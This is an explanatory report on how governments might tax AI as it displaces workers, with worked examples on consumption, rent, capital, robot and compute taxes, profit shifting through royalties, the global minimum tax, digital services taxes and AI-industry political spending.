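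If the employer keeps that money as profit, the 21 percent corporate tax on it comes to $18,400. The government collects the same amount if the AI seller has no competitors and can charge the employer almost $107,650, because the seller then makes the extra profit. But if AI companies and employers both compete on price, the employers' customers get the $87,650 through lower prices, and there is no extra profit to tax. If the worker finds a new job at $60,000, the government also collects about $14,200 in tax on those wages.

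| Federal tax after the replacement | Employer or AI seller keeps the gain | Competition passes the gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Worker finds a $60,000 job | $32,600 | $14,200 |
| Worker stays out of work | $18,400 | About $0 |

The government ends up with more than its original $28,500 in only one of the four cases, even before paying the worker any benefits.

Price and Suresh simulated these scenarios for the whole economy, once with AI displacing 10 percent of the workforce and once with AI displacing everyone. They found that extra corporate tax would not make up for the lost tax on labor unless rates rose sharply. Corporate rates would have to roughly double to match those on labor. In the example above, a rate of about 33 percent would be enough, but the example assumes that companies now pay the full 21 percent. Deductions usually lower the rate they actually pay, and many of the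 workers most exposed to AI pay higher tax rates than the worker in the example.

Cheap AI sold by many competitors is the best case for customers and the worst for the government. But if buyers spend their $87,650 on other things, the government can tax the resulting wages and profits. Revenue falls most if total spending drops along with prices, so Price and Suresh recommend using monetary or fiscal policy to keep spending up if AI causes deflation. They also warn that even if displaced workers find jobs with similar pay, the shock to the budget would be as large as a recession's.

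The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) considers these worries overstated. It argues that the tax base would erode only if labor's share of income fell dramatically and stayed low for years. It thinks this is highly unlikely because it expects most displaced workers to move to other occupations, and it advises governments not to redesign their taxes around a decline that may not happen.

Even a dramatic fall in labor's share need not reduce tax revenue in dollars. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists (set out in full in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the economy is growing by 15 percent a year by 2030, which makes up for workers' smaller share of it. Taxes on wages would still raise about as much as without AI, or somewhat less if high earners lost the most. Taxing away a tenth of the extra output, which goes to owners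 of capital, would raise about $1.1 trillion a year, more than the net cost of the poverty-line basic income.

Existing taxes would not automatically collect that much. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers a much milder case, in which AI adds half a percentage point to yearly productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. After 30 years, federal debt is lower by 39 percent of GDP than it would otherwise be. Only about 2 of those 39 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. About 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, such as pensions that rise only with prices. A government that wanted retirees and public services to share in the growth would lose most of the improvement.

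World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* adds that job losses might have no automatic effect on the budget beyond changes in total output and in who receives the income. That is reasonable, but the second change matters a great deal if the government taxes profits more lightly than wages.

### The candidate taxes

| Tax | What the government charges | Who probably ends up paying | What it discourages |
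|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Households' purchases | Everyone who spends, including people living on a basic income | Buying things that people could make at home or get untaxed |
| Economic rents | Income above what was needed to call forth the activity | Owners of monopolies, land and other scarce assets | Very little, if officials can measure the rent |
| Capital income | Profits, interest and dividends | Owners at first, and possibly workers later | Saving and investment |
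| Robots | Owning or running a machine | Firms that automate, then their customers | Automation |
| Compute | Chips and data centers, or their use | AI companies, then their customers | Building and using computing capacity |
| Tokens | Text or data that an AI produces or processes | Users of AI | Using AI, including where it helps workers |

Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* is the most developed guide to choosing among these taxes. It divides the future into two stages. In the first, labor's share of income shrinks, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems produce most of the value, and much of it goes into expanding them. For the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption and economic rents and leaving machines mostly untaxed. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council, but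 the company had no say in the work.

### Taxing what people spend

One response to falling wages would be to tax them at a higher rate. Korinek and Lockwood show why this eventually fails. If *s* is labor's share of output and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their work when the tax rises, the most that a tax on labor can raise, as a fraction of output, is

*s* / (1 + *εs*)

With *ε* at 0.5, the maximum revenue is 46 percent of output when labor's share is 60 percent, and 37 percent when it is 45 percent. When labor's share is 1 percent, the maximum is also about 1 percent, and the government would have to take nearly all of every paycheck to raise it.

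A consumption tax still raises revenue when wages are low, because buyers pay it wherever their money came from. A 25 percent sales tax has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages combined with a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. Someone who earns $100 can buy $80 worth of goods under either the sales tax or the wage tax, but an heir who has never worked pays only the sales tax.

A tax on capital income also reaches the heir, but it penalizes saving. If someone saves $1,000 at 5 percent interest, they have about $4,320 after 30 years. A 40 percent tax on the interest cuts that by 44 percent, to about $2,430. Money they spend today escapes the tax, so they have a reason to spend now instead of saving. A constant 25 percent sales tax takes the same fraction of their money whether they spend it today or in 30 years.

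The tax rates needed are high. Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that replacing all current US taxes with a single consumption tax would take a rate of about 37.5 percent, without funding a basic income. Many countries could build on their existing value-added tax, a consumption tax collected at each stage of production, but the US has no federal one.

People who live on a basic income would also pay the tax. With a 25 percent sales tax, a payment of $16,000 buys only $12,800 worth of goods, so the government would have to pay $20,000 to cover the $16,000 worth it had promised. Poorer people would still gain overall. Someone who spends $200,000 a year, including the tax, pays $40,000 in tax and gets $20,000 back, while someone who spends only the $20,000 payment pays $4,000 in tax. Retirees have a stronger objection, because many of them paid income tax on their wages, saved what was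 left, and would now be taxed again when they spent it.

Korinek and Lockwood also suggest a progressive version, which taxes each person's income minus their net savings at rising rates. The main limit on the tax would then be people's ability to avoid it, by buying from sellers who don't report the sale or by doing more for themselves. Governments could respond by taxing online services, which are easy to monitor, more heavily than goods with a large black market.

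Consumption taxes raise nothing until people spend, which is their main weakness. An AI billionaire who spends only a tiny fraction of their fortune and reinvests the rest pays very little tax, possibly for their whole life.

### Taxing exceptional profits

Suppose an AI company invests $100 and gets back $130 a year later, when $110 would have been enough to persuade it to invest. The extra $20 is economic rent. A tax on that $20 alone would leave the company just as willing to invest.

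A cash-flow tax can do this without anyone having to know that $110 would be a normal payback. At a 40 percent rate, the company deducts the whole $100 when it invests, which saves it $40 in tax. A year later it pays 40 percent of the $130, or $52. It has put in $60 of its own money and gets back $78, the same 30 percent return it would earn without the tax. If the investment had paid back only $110, the government would have given up $40 and received $44 a year later, which is just a normal return. The government gains only from the part of the return above normal.

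This works only if the government shares in losses as fully as in gains. Suppose ten startups each invest $100, nine of them lose everything, and the tenth gets back $1,100. Together they earned 10 percent, which is what investors required, even though the winner seems to have made an enormous excess profit. A windfall tax on the winner, with no refunds for the nine losers, would make the group a bad investment. Korinek and Lockwood warn that a very high return may be payment for a risk that happened to turn out well. That makes rents hard to identify in an industry as uncertain as AI.

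There may also not be enough rent to tax. Land and other natural resources are the classic source, but they receive only about 5 percent of the world's income, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. US taxes at all levels of government come to about 25 percent of GDP, so even a 100 percent tax on a 5 percent share would replace only a fifth of them. Monopoly profits from AI could be much larger, but competition would eliminate them, as it does in the right-hand column of the table for the $100,000 worker.

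The corporate tax already works somewhat like a tax on rents, because companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts a normal return. That supports the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah's suggestion, in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, that raising corporate tax may be easier than inventing an AI tax if the aim is just to recover lost revenue. The lost revenue may include more than income and payroll taxes. Bogenschneider of Texas A&M points out in the same article that people also pay sales and property taxes, which AI does not.

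### Robots, chips and tokens

Suppose a hospital can pay $95 for an AI to process its forms or $100 for a clerk to do it. A 10 percent tax on tokens raises the price of the AI to $104.50, so the hospital hires the clerk. The work now costs $5 more, and the government collects nothing from the token tax. Taxes on business inputs can also pile up. If a law firm passes the tax on its AI on to a factory it works for, and the factory pays the tax on its own AI, the factory's customers end up paying both.

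For these reasons Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing AI that businesses use, at least for now. They would tax a consumer's chatbot subscription or a home-cleaning robot's services, but exempt AI used in factories and research. They are most critical of taxes on compute, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

Under this exemption, a company that replaces its support staff with AI pays no token tax, while a student who subscribes to a chatbot does. Such a tax could raise some money, but it would not slow job displacement or tax most of the people who profit from it.

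The hospital example also assumes that the clerk could do something else worth $100. If she would otherwise be unemployed, hiring her wastes much less and may even benefit society, which is the starting point of the case for taxing robots.

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles model workers who choose between routine and non-routine occupations when they are young and can't switch later. Cheaper robots reduce the pay of workers already in routine jobs, and taxing robots supports their pay in a way that an ordinary income tax can't. The best policy in the model is to tax robots until these workers retire and then end the tax, since younger people can choose other occupations. That reason for ending the tax would not hold if AI could do the non-routine jobs too.

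Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning also find a case for a small robot tax in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023). Their estimates of the best rate range from 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, or $1,000 to $3,700 on a $100,000 machine. They show that this rate can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises. A tax of this size might protect some wages, but it would not fund a basic income.

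These papers contradict Korinek and Lockwood less than they seem to, because Korinek and Lockwood study taxes as a source of revenue. They acknowledge work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which a tax on machines that replace workers encourages inventors to develop machines that help workers instead. Such a tax can be worth some lost efficiency when the government has no cheap way to redistribute income afterward. But once AI has made most labor nearly worthless, inventors can do little to raise its value, so this reason for the tax disappears.

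Governments have little experience with any of these taxes. South Korea's "robot tax" was really a cut in a tax credit for investing in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* cites research suggesting that the policy may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. The paper also reports that lawmakers in Virginia have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to the electricity that data centers use. Such a tax is easy to calculate because utilities already measure electricity use, but it is much harder to tell how much of the electricity went to AI rather than ordinary computing. Companies can also move the computing elsewhere.

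### If AI systems reinvest what they earn

Korinek and Lockwood's advice changes completely in their second stage. An AI company that ran itself and put nearly everything it earned into data centers and power plants would pay few wages, report little profit, and produce little for people to consume. Taxes on wages, profits and consumption would therefore collect little from it. The government would have to tax the company's growing stock of capital directly, including its compute and robots.

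Korinek and Lockwood compare setting a tax on capital owned by AI systems to deciding how much of a growing tree to harvest. Suppose AI systems own capital worth $1,000 billion that would grow by 20 percent a year untaxed. A yearly tax of 4 percent on the whole stock raises $48 billion in the first year and slows growth to about 15 percent. A 10 percent tax raises $120 billion in the first year but slows growth to 8 percent. After about 15 years, the lower tax brings in more money each year than the higher one.

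In their basic model, the best rate depends only on how much people prefer having things now rather than later, and comes to about 4 percent a year. Because the tax applies to the whole stock of capital, it takes 24 percent of the first year's growth in the example. The 4 percent figure also relies on a convenient assumption about how willing people are to give up consumption today for more in the future. With a value that Korinek and Lockwood consider closer to the evidence, the best rate rises to about 11 percent.

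The model assumes that a government could still collect the tax. By this stage, AI systems or a few owners would hold nearly all the capital, and the government would depend on them for nearly all its revenue. A country that followed the advice not to tax compute in the first stage would have to introduce the tax when the people or AI systems opposing it were richest.

### Would a tax on capital help workers or hurt them?

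Trammell and Patel want a much broader tax, a global and highly progressive one on capital or the income from it. Without such a tax, they argue, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when AI takes over most work, and to their heirs.

Trammell and Patel revise the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. When machines needed workers to run them, building more machines made workers scarcer, which raised wages and lowered the return on the next machine. If machines can run themselves, this effect no longer limits inequality. A $10 million fortune that grows by 8 percent a year is worth about $469 million after 50 years, while a $1 million fortune that grows by 5 percent is worth $11.5 million. The larger fortune goes from 10 times the size of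 the smaller one to 41 times.

About 42 percent of Americans own no shares, so they would not be taking part at all. Most people also can't invest in private companies, which include many AI startups and hold 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

Trammell and Patel concede that taxing capital would discourage saving. They expect this to do more damage in an automated economy than it does today, because growth would come mostly from building up capital. The tax would also have to be global, since investors could otherwise move their money to another country. In a note added in January 2026, they accepted that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would be more efficient. They object that it would still let a few people come to own everything, and they believe that ownership brings power.

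Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that during the transition the tax would hurt the workers it is meant to help, even if every country adopted it. Suppose each worker in an economy produces $100,000 a year using $400,000 of capital, and earns $60,000. Savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax, and machines lose 6 percent of their value each year, so capital has to earn 10 percent. If the government takes half of the net return, capital has to earn 8 percent to leave savers with 4, plus the 6 percent for lost value, or 14 percent in total. Investments that earn less don't get made.

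In a standard model of production, a capital tax eventually shrinks capital per worker to about $228,000 and lowers the wage to about $48,000. The tax raises about $9,000 per worker. Even if the government gives workers all of it, they end up with $57,000, less than they had before the tax. The more easily machines can replace workers, the more firms cut back on capital when it becomes expensive. Albrecht argues that the same features of AI that make inequality rise sharply in Trammell and Patel's scenario also make a capital tax backfire.

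He also doubts that labor's share will fall to zero. For that to happen, each additional machine would have to keep earning more than savers demand, however many machines already exist. AI hardware may lose 30 percent of its value a year because it becomes obsolete so quickly, so each new machine might have to earn 33 percent a year, indefinitely. If returns eventually drop below that, capital's share could stop at 70 or 80 percent, and workers would still earn wages that the tax could reduce.

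The result in this example depends on savers refusing to invest for less than 4 percent. A billionaire who already has everything they want might keep saving at 2 percent, and would then bear most of the tax. The loss to workers also takes years to appear, because existing data centers remain when their owners' taxes go up. And if wages do fall almost to zero, the risk of lowering them is no longer much of an objection to the tax, while people with neither wages nor shares would depend on whatever the government could collect.

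Albrecht notes that even then, the government could tax consumption or land instead. He therefore agrees with Trammell and Patel more than their dispute suggests. A consumption tax would probably do less harm than a capital tax as a way to fund a basic income. The case for taxing capital is strongest for people who also want to keep ownership from concentrating.

Taxing large inheritances might achieve some of that with less economic harm. Trammell and Patel cite research finding that around half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they expected. Taxing that money would do little to discourage saving.

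## Why is it hard to collect tax from AI companies?

A profits tax raises money only if companies report profits, and some of the best-known AI companies report very little profit. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times that of a year earlier, but its costs also grew, and it made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The big profits are at Nvidia, which makes the chips that many AI systems run on. Xinhua reported in November that Nvidia had earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter.

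### What a tax on AI profits would pay each adult

At that pace, Nvidia would earn $261 billion in a year. An extra 21 percent tax on those earnings, matching the existing US corporate rate, would raise about $55 billion. Divided among 267 million American adults, that is $205 a year, or $17 a month, compared with the $1,000 a month Andrew Yang proposed as a basic income.

Taxing Anthropic would raise almost nothing, even on a generous measure of its profit. Its third-quarter loss included $2 billion for a program that matches employees' donations. Excluding that charge and share-based pay, Nolan reports, the company had a profit margin of 15 percent, or about $10 billion a year at the current pace.

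| What the government taxes at an extra 21 percent | Yearly profit | Revenue | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's adjusted profit | $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 |
| Nvidia's profit | $261 billion | $55 billion | $205 |
| All the extra output in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030 | $10.8 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $8,500 |

For now, AI profits are far too small to fund a basic income, but they could pay for more targeted help. The $55 billion would come to about $8,000 for each of the 6.9 million Americans who were unemployed in November.

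Paying every adult $12,000 from a 21 percent tax would take about $15 trillion in taxable profit a year, nearly 60 times what Nvidia earns. AI could conceivably produce gains on roughly that scale, as the last row of the table shows. But the $8,500 depends on every dollar of extra output becoming profit, going to companies the US can tax, and being reported in the year it is earned.

Nvidia's profit isn't a safe base for permanent payments either. Much of it comes from AI companies and cloud providers that are spending heavily in the hope of future income. If these companies stopped expanding, they might report higher profits, but Nvidia would sell fewer chips.

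### How a valuable company can owe little tax

Before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, investors expected the company to seek a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Corporate tax applies to what a company earns this year, after deductions, rather than to the many years of earnings that investors expect and that its share price reflects.

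One large deduction is for investment. Since 2025, US law has let companies deduct the full cost of most equipment, including chips and servers, in the first year, along with the cost of research done in the US. Suppose an AI company takes in $50 billion, spends $20 billion on running costs and buys $30 billion of chips. It has no taxable profit that year, although the chips will go on earning money. It would continue to owe nothing as long as it spent all the money left after running costs on new chips. If it bought none the next year, it would owe 21 percent of $30 billion, or $6.3 billion.

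This isn't necessarily a flaw, because the government gets its money later, when the investment pays off, as with the cash-flow tax described earlier. But people who have lost their wages need money every month, and AI companies may keep expanding for years. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. According to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), about $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year of the company's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

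Past losses can delay tax further. A US company can carry its losses forward and use them to cancel up to 80 percent of its taxable profit in later years. If a company lost $40 billion while building its business and then earned $10 billion a year, it would pay tax on only $2 billion a year for the first five years.

However, a huge accounting loss doesn't prove that a company will owe no tax, because tax authorities have their own definition of profit. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but AP notes that $94 billion of it was an accounting adjustment. The company had borrowed using notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable and points out that it took in $3.9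 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of the year.

The shareholders' gains also mostly escape tax for now. A founder whose shares rise from $1 billion to $10 billion owes no income tax on the gain until they sell, and they can borrow against the shares in the meantime. If they die before selling, their heirs can sell without paying tax on the earlier gain, although a large estate may owe estate tax. Companies that invest in AI also generally owe no tax on their gains until they sell the shares. Amazon, for example, reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly on its shares in Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

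Employees are an exception, because governments usually tax shares given as pay. The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026) describes share awards made through Anthropic's Dublin operation. Ireland can tax these awards much like wages.

Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, has suggested that AI companies pay tax in shares instead of cash (Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026)). A company could pay this way even in a year when it made no profit. One percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $15 billion, or $56 for each American adult.

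### Where the rest of the money goes

AI companies also pass much of their revenue on to others. The Irish Times' *Anthropic tells investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its service, is above 80 percent, but only before it shares revenue with partners such as Amazon or pays to train its models. Cape Fear Advisors found that payments to Microsoft, a part-owner, dominate OpenAI's costs.

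A tax on companies that build AI models would miss chip makers and cloud providers. Including them would raise more money but would also require a definition of AI profit. Microsoft sells computing power to AI companies, AI features to offices and ordinary software to almost everyone, often in the same contract. It could classify each sale as whichever type was taxed least. A higher tax on all corporate profits would avoid this problem but would also fall on supermarkets and railways.

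Customers receive part of the gain too. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

### One subscription sold in France

Profit shifting means booking profits in low-tax countries even though the sales or the work took place elsewhere. An AI company can do this more easily than a restaurant because its most valuable asset is the right to use a model, and a subsidiary in any country can own that right.

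Suppose an American company sells a subscription in France for €120 a year. France collects €20 of that in value-added tax (VAT). The other €100 goes to the company's Irish subsidiary, which signs the contracts with European customers. The Irish subsidiary pays €5.50 to a French office for marketing and €30 for computing. It also pays a €60 royalty to a third subsidiary, which owns the right to use the model outside the US and is based somewhere with no corporate tax.

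| Where | Profit | Tax without a minimum rate | Tax with a 15 percent minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| French office | €0.50 | €0.13 | €0.13 |
| Irish sales company | €4.50 | €0.56 | €0.68 |
| Owner of the model rights | €60.00 | €0 | €9.00 |
| Total | €65.00 | €0.69 | €9.80 |

France taxes corporate profit at 25 percent, so it would get €16.25 if all the profit were taxable there. Instead it gets 13 cents, because the French office earns only a small fee for marketing.

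The tax owed depends on the size of the royalty. Tax rules require related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would. But nobody sells the complete foreign rights to a leading AI model on an open market, so tax officials have no similar sale to compare with. The subsidiary may have bought the rights for €500 million before anyone knew whether the model would work. If the rights now earn €5 billion a year, the company can say the subsidiary took a risk and got lucky. Officials would then have to show that the original price was too low.

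Some of France's loss would occur even without avoidance. The usual international rules mostly let countries tax profits where companies operate, and a company may need hardly any operations in France to sell to people there online. If its researchers work in California and its computers are in Ireland, France has little claim to the profit, even if the company's prices are honest.

The company might also keep the rights in the United States, which taxes much of what American companies earn from foreign customers at a reduced rate of about 14 percent. The US would then collect around €8.40 on the €60 royalty, and France would still get 13 cents.

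### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax, also called Pillar Two, is meant to make groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million pay at least 15 percent tax in every country where they report profits. If a group pays less somewhere, governments can charge a top-up tax for the difference. In the French example, the subsidiary that owns the model rights owes no local tax, so the top-up is €9.

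The country where the subsidiary is based has the first claim to that €9 if it has adopted a suitable minimum tax of its own. If it hasn't, the parent company's home country can collect it. If neither country does, other countries where the group operates can collect it.

The system is now running, and *Analysis of the First Global Pillar Two Filing Season* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a review of companies' first filings in 34 jurisdictions. But much of the money may go to tax havens because of the order in which countries can claim it. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda all expect substantial windfalls. Speck asks whether this means the tax is working or whether countries will now compete for companies in other ways, such as through tax incentives. Both could be true. The company in the example pays 14 times as much tax as before, so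 it has less reason to shift profits. But France, where the customer lives and where workers may have lost their jobs, gets no more than before.

In January 2026, more than 140 countries agreed that the minimum tax would operate alongside existing US rules. For financial years starting in 2026, groups with a US parent are exempt from the second and third claims. Foreign governments can still make the first claim, on profits reported in their own countries. If the subsidiary in the example were in a country without a minimum tax, France could no longer use the backstop to collect any of the €9.

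The US has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it is less strict than the 15 percent global minimum because it mostly combines a company's profits from different foreign countries. If a company earns €60 in a country with no tax and €60 in a country that charges 30 percent, it pays an average of 15 percent and may owe the US little or nothing more. The global minimum would apply to the untaxed €60 separately.

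Data centers also reduce the top-up tax. The global rules exempt profit equal to a small percentage of a group's payroll and physical assets in each country, and that percentage will fall to 5 percent by 2033. At that rate, a data center worth €10 billion could shield €500 million of profit a year from the tax. A low-tax country that attracted a data center could therefore also attract some lightly taxed profit.

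### Taxes on digital sales, and the American response

Some countries now tax revenue instead of waiting for a share of the profit. A digital services tax takes a small percentage of what large technology companies earn from users in a country. In the example, a 3 percent tax on the €100 subscription would bring France €3, more than 20 times what it gets from corporate tax, and the royalty would not reduce that amount.

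The drawback of a tax on revenue is that companies owe it even when they lose money. A 3 percent tax would take a tenth of the profit of a company that keeps 30 percent of its revenue as profit, but more than half the profit of one that keeps 5 percent. On Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the tax would have been $510 million, nearly doubling the company's operating loss. Companies may also pass the tax on to their customers by raising prices.

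Existing digital services taxes are also narrow. Britain's 2 percent tax applies to revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary subscription to an AI model. The tax raises roughly £800 million a year, or about £15 for each British adult.

Extending digital services taxes to AI would risk a trade war. In June 2026, President Trump threatened an immediate 100 percent tariff on goods from any country that taxes American digital services (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). The threat came a day after the EU had ratified a trade deal with the US, and the EU refused to back down (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). Britain sells the US goods worth around £60 billion a year (Ingham, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech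 giants*), so even a small chance of losing much of that trade could outweigh £800 million in tax. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, so that trade talks with the US could resume.

An AI levy large enough to help fund a basic income would give the US more reason to retaliate, because it would take more money from American companies. Countries acting together would be harder to punish than Canada was alone, but they would have to trust each other not to make separate deals with the US.

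### Countries with displaced workers and no AI companies

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) shows how much depends on who owns the AI. It models a country where robots take over routine work and AI does much of the office work. In the model, AI companies charge well above their costs, and the extra profit equals about 13 percent of the country's output. Wossnig, a researcher at University College London, then changes where the companies' owners live.

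If an AI company's owners live in the country, as they largely do in the US, the government can tax the profit through ordinary taxes on dividends, capital gains or wealth. If they live abroad, the profit leaves the country as license fees. Local firms deduct these fees as a business cost, so corporate tax collects almost nothing from them. Wossnig compared several policies for a country whose AI companies are owned abroad, such as Britain.

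| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Share of the country's capital owned abroad |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on license fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The right-hand column matters because the AI owners use their profits to buy local companies and equipment. If nothing stops them, they end up owning most of the country's capital, and a government that had failed to tax their AI income would have to tax them on everything else as well. In a version of the model where they take all their profits home as goods instead, they end up owning none of the country's capital.

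Moving the computers abroad did not change the levy's long-run revenue, because the levy depends on sales to local customers. But moving where the company books its income did reduce tax revenue. With several taxes in force together, the government collected 5.3 percent of output instead of 7.6 percent when the owner could easily shift income elsewhere.

A 10 percent levy could raise 3.7 percent of the country's output only in a distant future where AI revenue equals about 37 percent of output. Anthropic's worldwide revenue is currently about 0.2 percent of US output. Wossnig also assumed the 13 percent profit rather than estimating it from data, although the ranking of the policies stayed the same when the assumed profit was larger or smaller. The 30 percent tax on license fees would conflict with many tax treaties, which cap such taxes at much lower rates.

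Even the simulated revenue might not be enough. In a report cited by Bloomberg Government, the nonprofit Windfall Trust found that displacement could cut rich countries' tax revenue by 15 percent in the worst case. These countries collect an average of about 34 percent of their output in tax, so they would lose revenue worth about 5 percent of output. The levy on AI revenue would not fully replace that, let alone pay for a basic income. In the simulation with all the computers kept in the country, the levy and the robot tax together raised 5.2 percent of output, just enough to replace the lost revenue.

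Good free or cheap models could also keep the money in the country, because foreign companies couldn't charge as much for theirs. In Wossnig's model, foreigners then buy up less of the country, but the government has no AI profit to tax, as in the earlier example of the $100,000 worker.

A country that sells work to foreigners is in a worse position. Suppose 100,000 people in a poor country answer calls for American companies, earn $6,000 a year each and pay 15 percent of it in taxes. If those companies switch to an American AI system, the workers lose $600 million a year and their government loses $90 million. A levy on sales to local customers, which recovers some revenue for Britain in the simulation, would collect nothing here because the companies buying the AI are American. The workers' government would need a share of taxes collected in the US, which no current agreement would give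 it.

### What companies can't easily move

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, thinks governments can rely on existing taxes. "You still have income, you still have consumption. You can tax them," he told Bloomberg Government. About 170 countries already have a VAT, and its main strength is that it applies where the customer is. In the French example, France gets its €20 wherever the company keeps its model rights.

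But the €20 comes from a household. A French law firm that bought the same subscription could claim the VAT back, as businesses normally do, and France would collect tax only when the firm's clients paid for its services.

Governments could instead divide a company's worldwide profit according to where its customers are. If a company made €10 billion in profit and 5 percent of its sales were in France, France would tax €500 million of that profit, which would raise €125 million at a 25 percent rate. Royalties between subsidiaries would cancel out, and the company would have to give up its French customers to escape the French tax. Many US states already divide companies' profits by sales.

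A 2021 agreement would have done this on a limited scale. Countries where the largest companies have customers would have shared the right to tax a quarter of those companies' profits above a 10 percent margin. Under that formula, they could now tax about $54 billion a year of Nvidia's profits and none of Anthropic's. The agreement never took effect. In autumn 2026, countries asked the OECD to draw up a plan for further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

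Governments could also tax data centers, which are harder to move than royalties. A company can move a royalty with a contract, but a data center needs land, cooling and a power connection that may take years to arrange, so the company can't quickly relocate it to avoid a tax. This advantage is short-lived. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year, only about a third of the original value is left after three years, and the company can install the replacements in another country. A tax on data centers also does little for countries that don't have any.

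The US government is in a much stronger position than most to tax AI companies because the leading ones are American. It can tax their foreign profits as well as their domestic ones. Moving their headquarters abroad on paper wouldn't necessarily let them avoid this, since US law still treats a company as American after such a move if the old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new one. *Why Doesn't the US Tax Its Big Corporations More?* (Milin) argues that the US taxes corporations less than similar countries do and could tax them more without becoming less competitive. *The future of US international corporate tax reform* (Clausing) calls for stronger US corporate taxes that fit better with international efforts. This would address a weakness in the 2026 arrangement, which leaves other countries relying heavily on the US to tax American companies' foreign profits.

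A small number of companies should also be easier to check than millions of small businesses. An AI company that bills by the token keeps detailed records of its sales, whereas a café can take cash and never report it. If ten companies earned most of the profit from AI, a tax authority could assign a permanent team to each. Large companies also lose some tax disputes. In 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that Apple had to pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes, even though Ireland had argued that it wasn't owed the money.

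But the case concerned tax from as far back as 2003. In 2023, Microsoft disclosed that the US tax authority was seeking another $28.9 billion for the years 2004 to 2013, in a dispute over how the company had divided its profits among countries. Microsoft said it would appeal. A government relying on that money for monthly payments would already have been waiting for a decade.

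## Can AI companies block or shape the taxes aimed at them?

Most of the tax rules that favor AI companies are ordinary laws that legislators could change. The companies have four sources of power over legislators. They can spend money on elections and lobbying, and they can build their data centers elsewhere. Governments increasingly depend on their products. The companies also know far more than officials about how their business works.

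AI companies don't have to stop a tax to escape most of it. Suppose Congress considers a tax on AI revenue that would raise $20 billion a year. If the companies persuade it to halve the rate and exempt sales to businesses, which make up three quarters of that revenue, the tax still passes but raises only $2.5 billion. Such requests can be reasonable. Korinek and Lockwood also recommend exempting sales to businesses, on efficiency grounds. But voters have a hard time telling a sensible exemption from a favor to the companies.

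### Money for candidates and lobbyists

AI companies, their leaders and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

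The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Both networks were formed to fight over regulation, so their record is only indirect evidence of whether AI companies can block or shape taxes.

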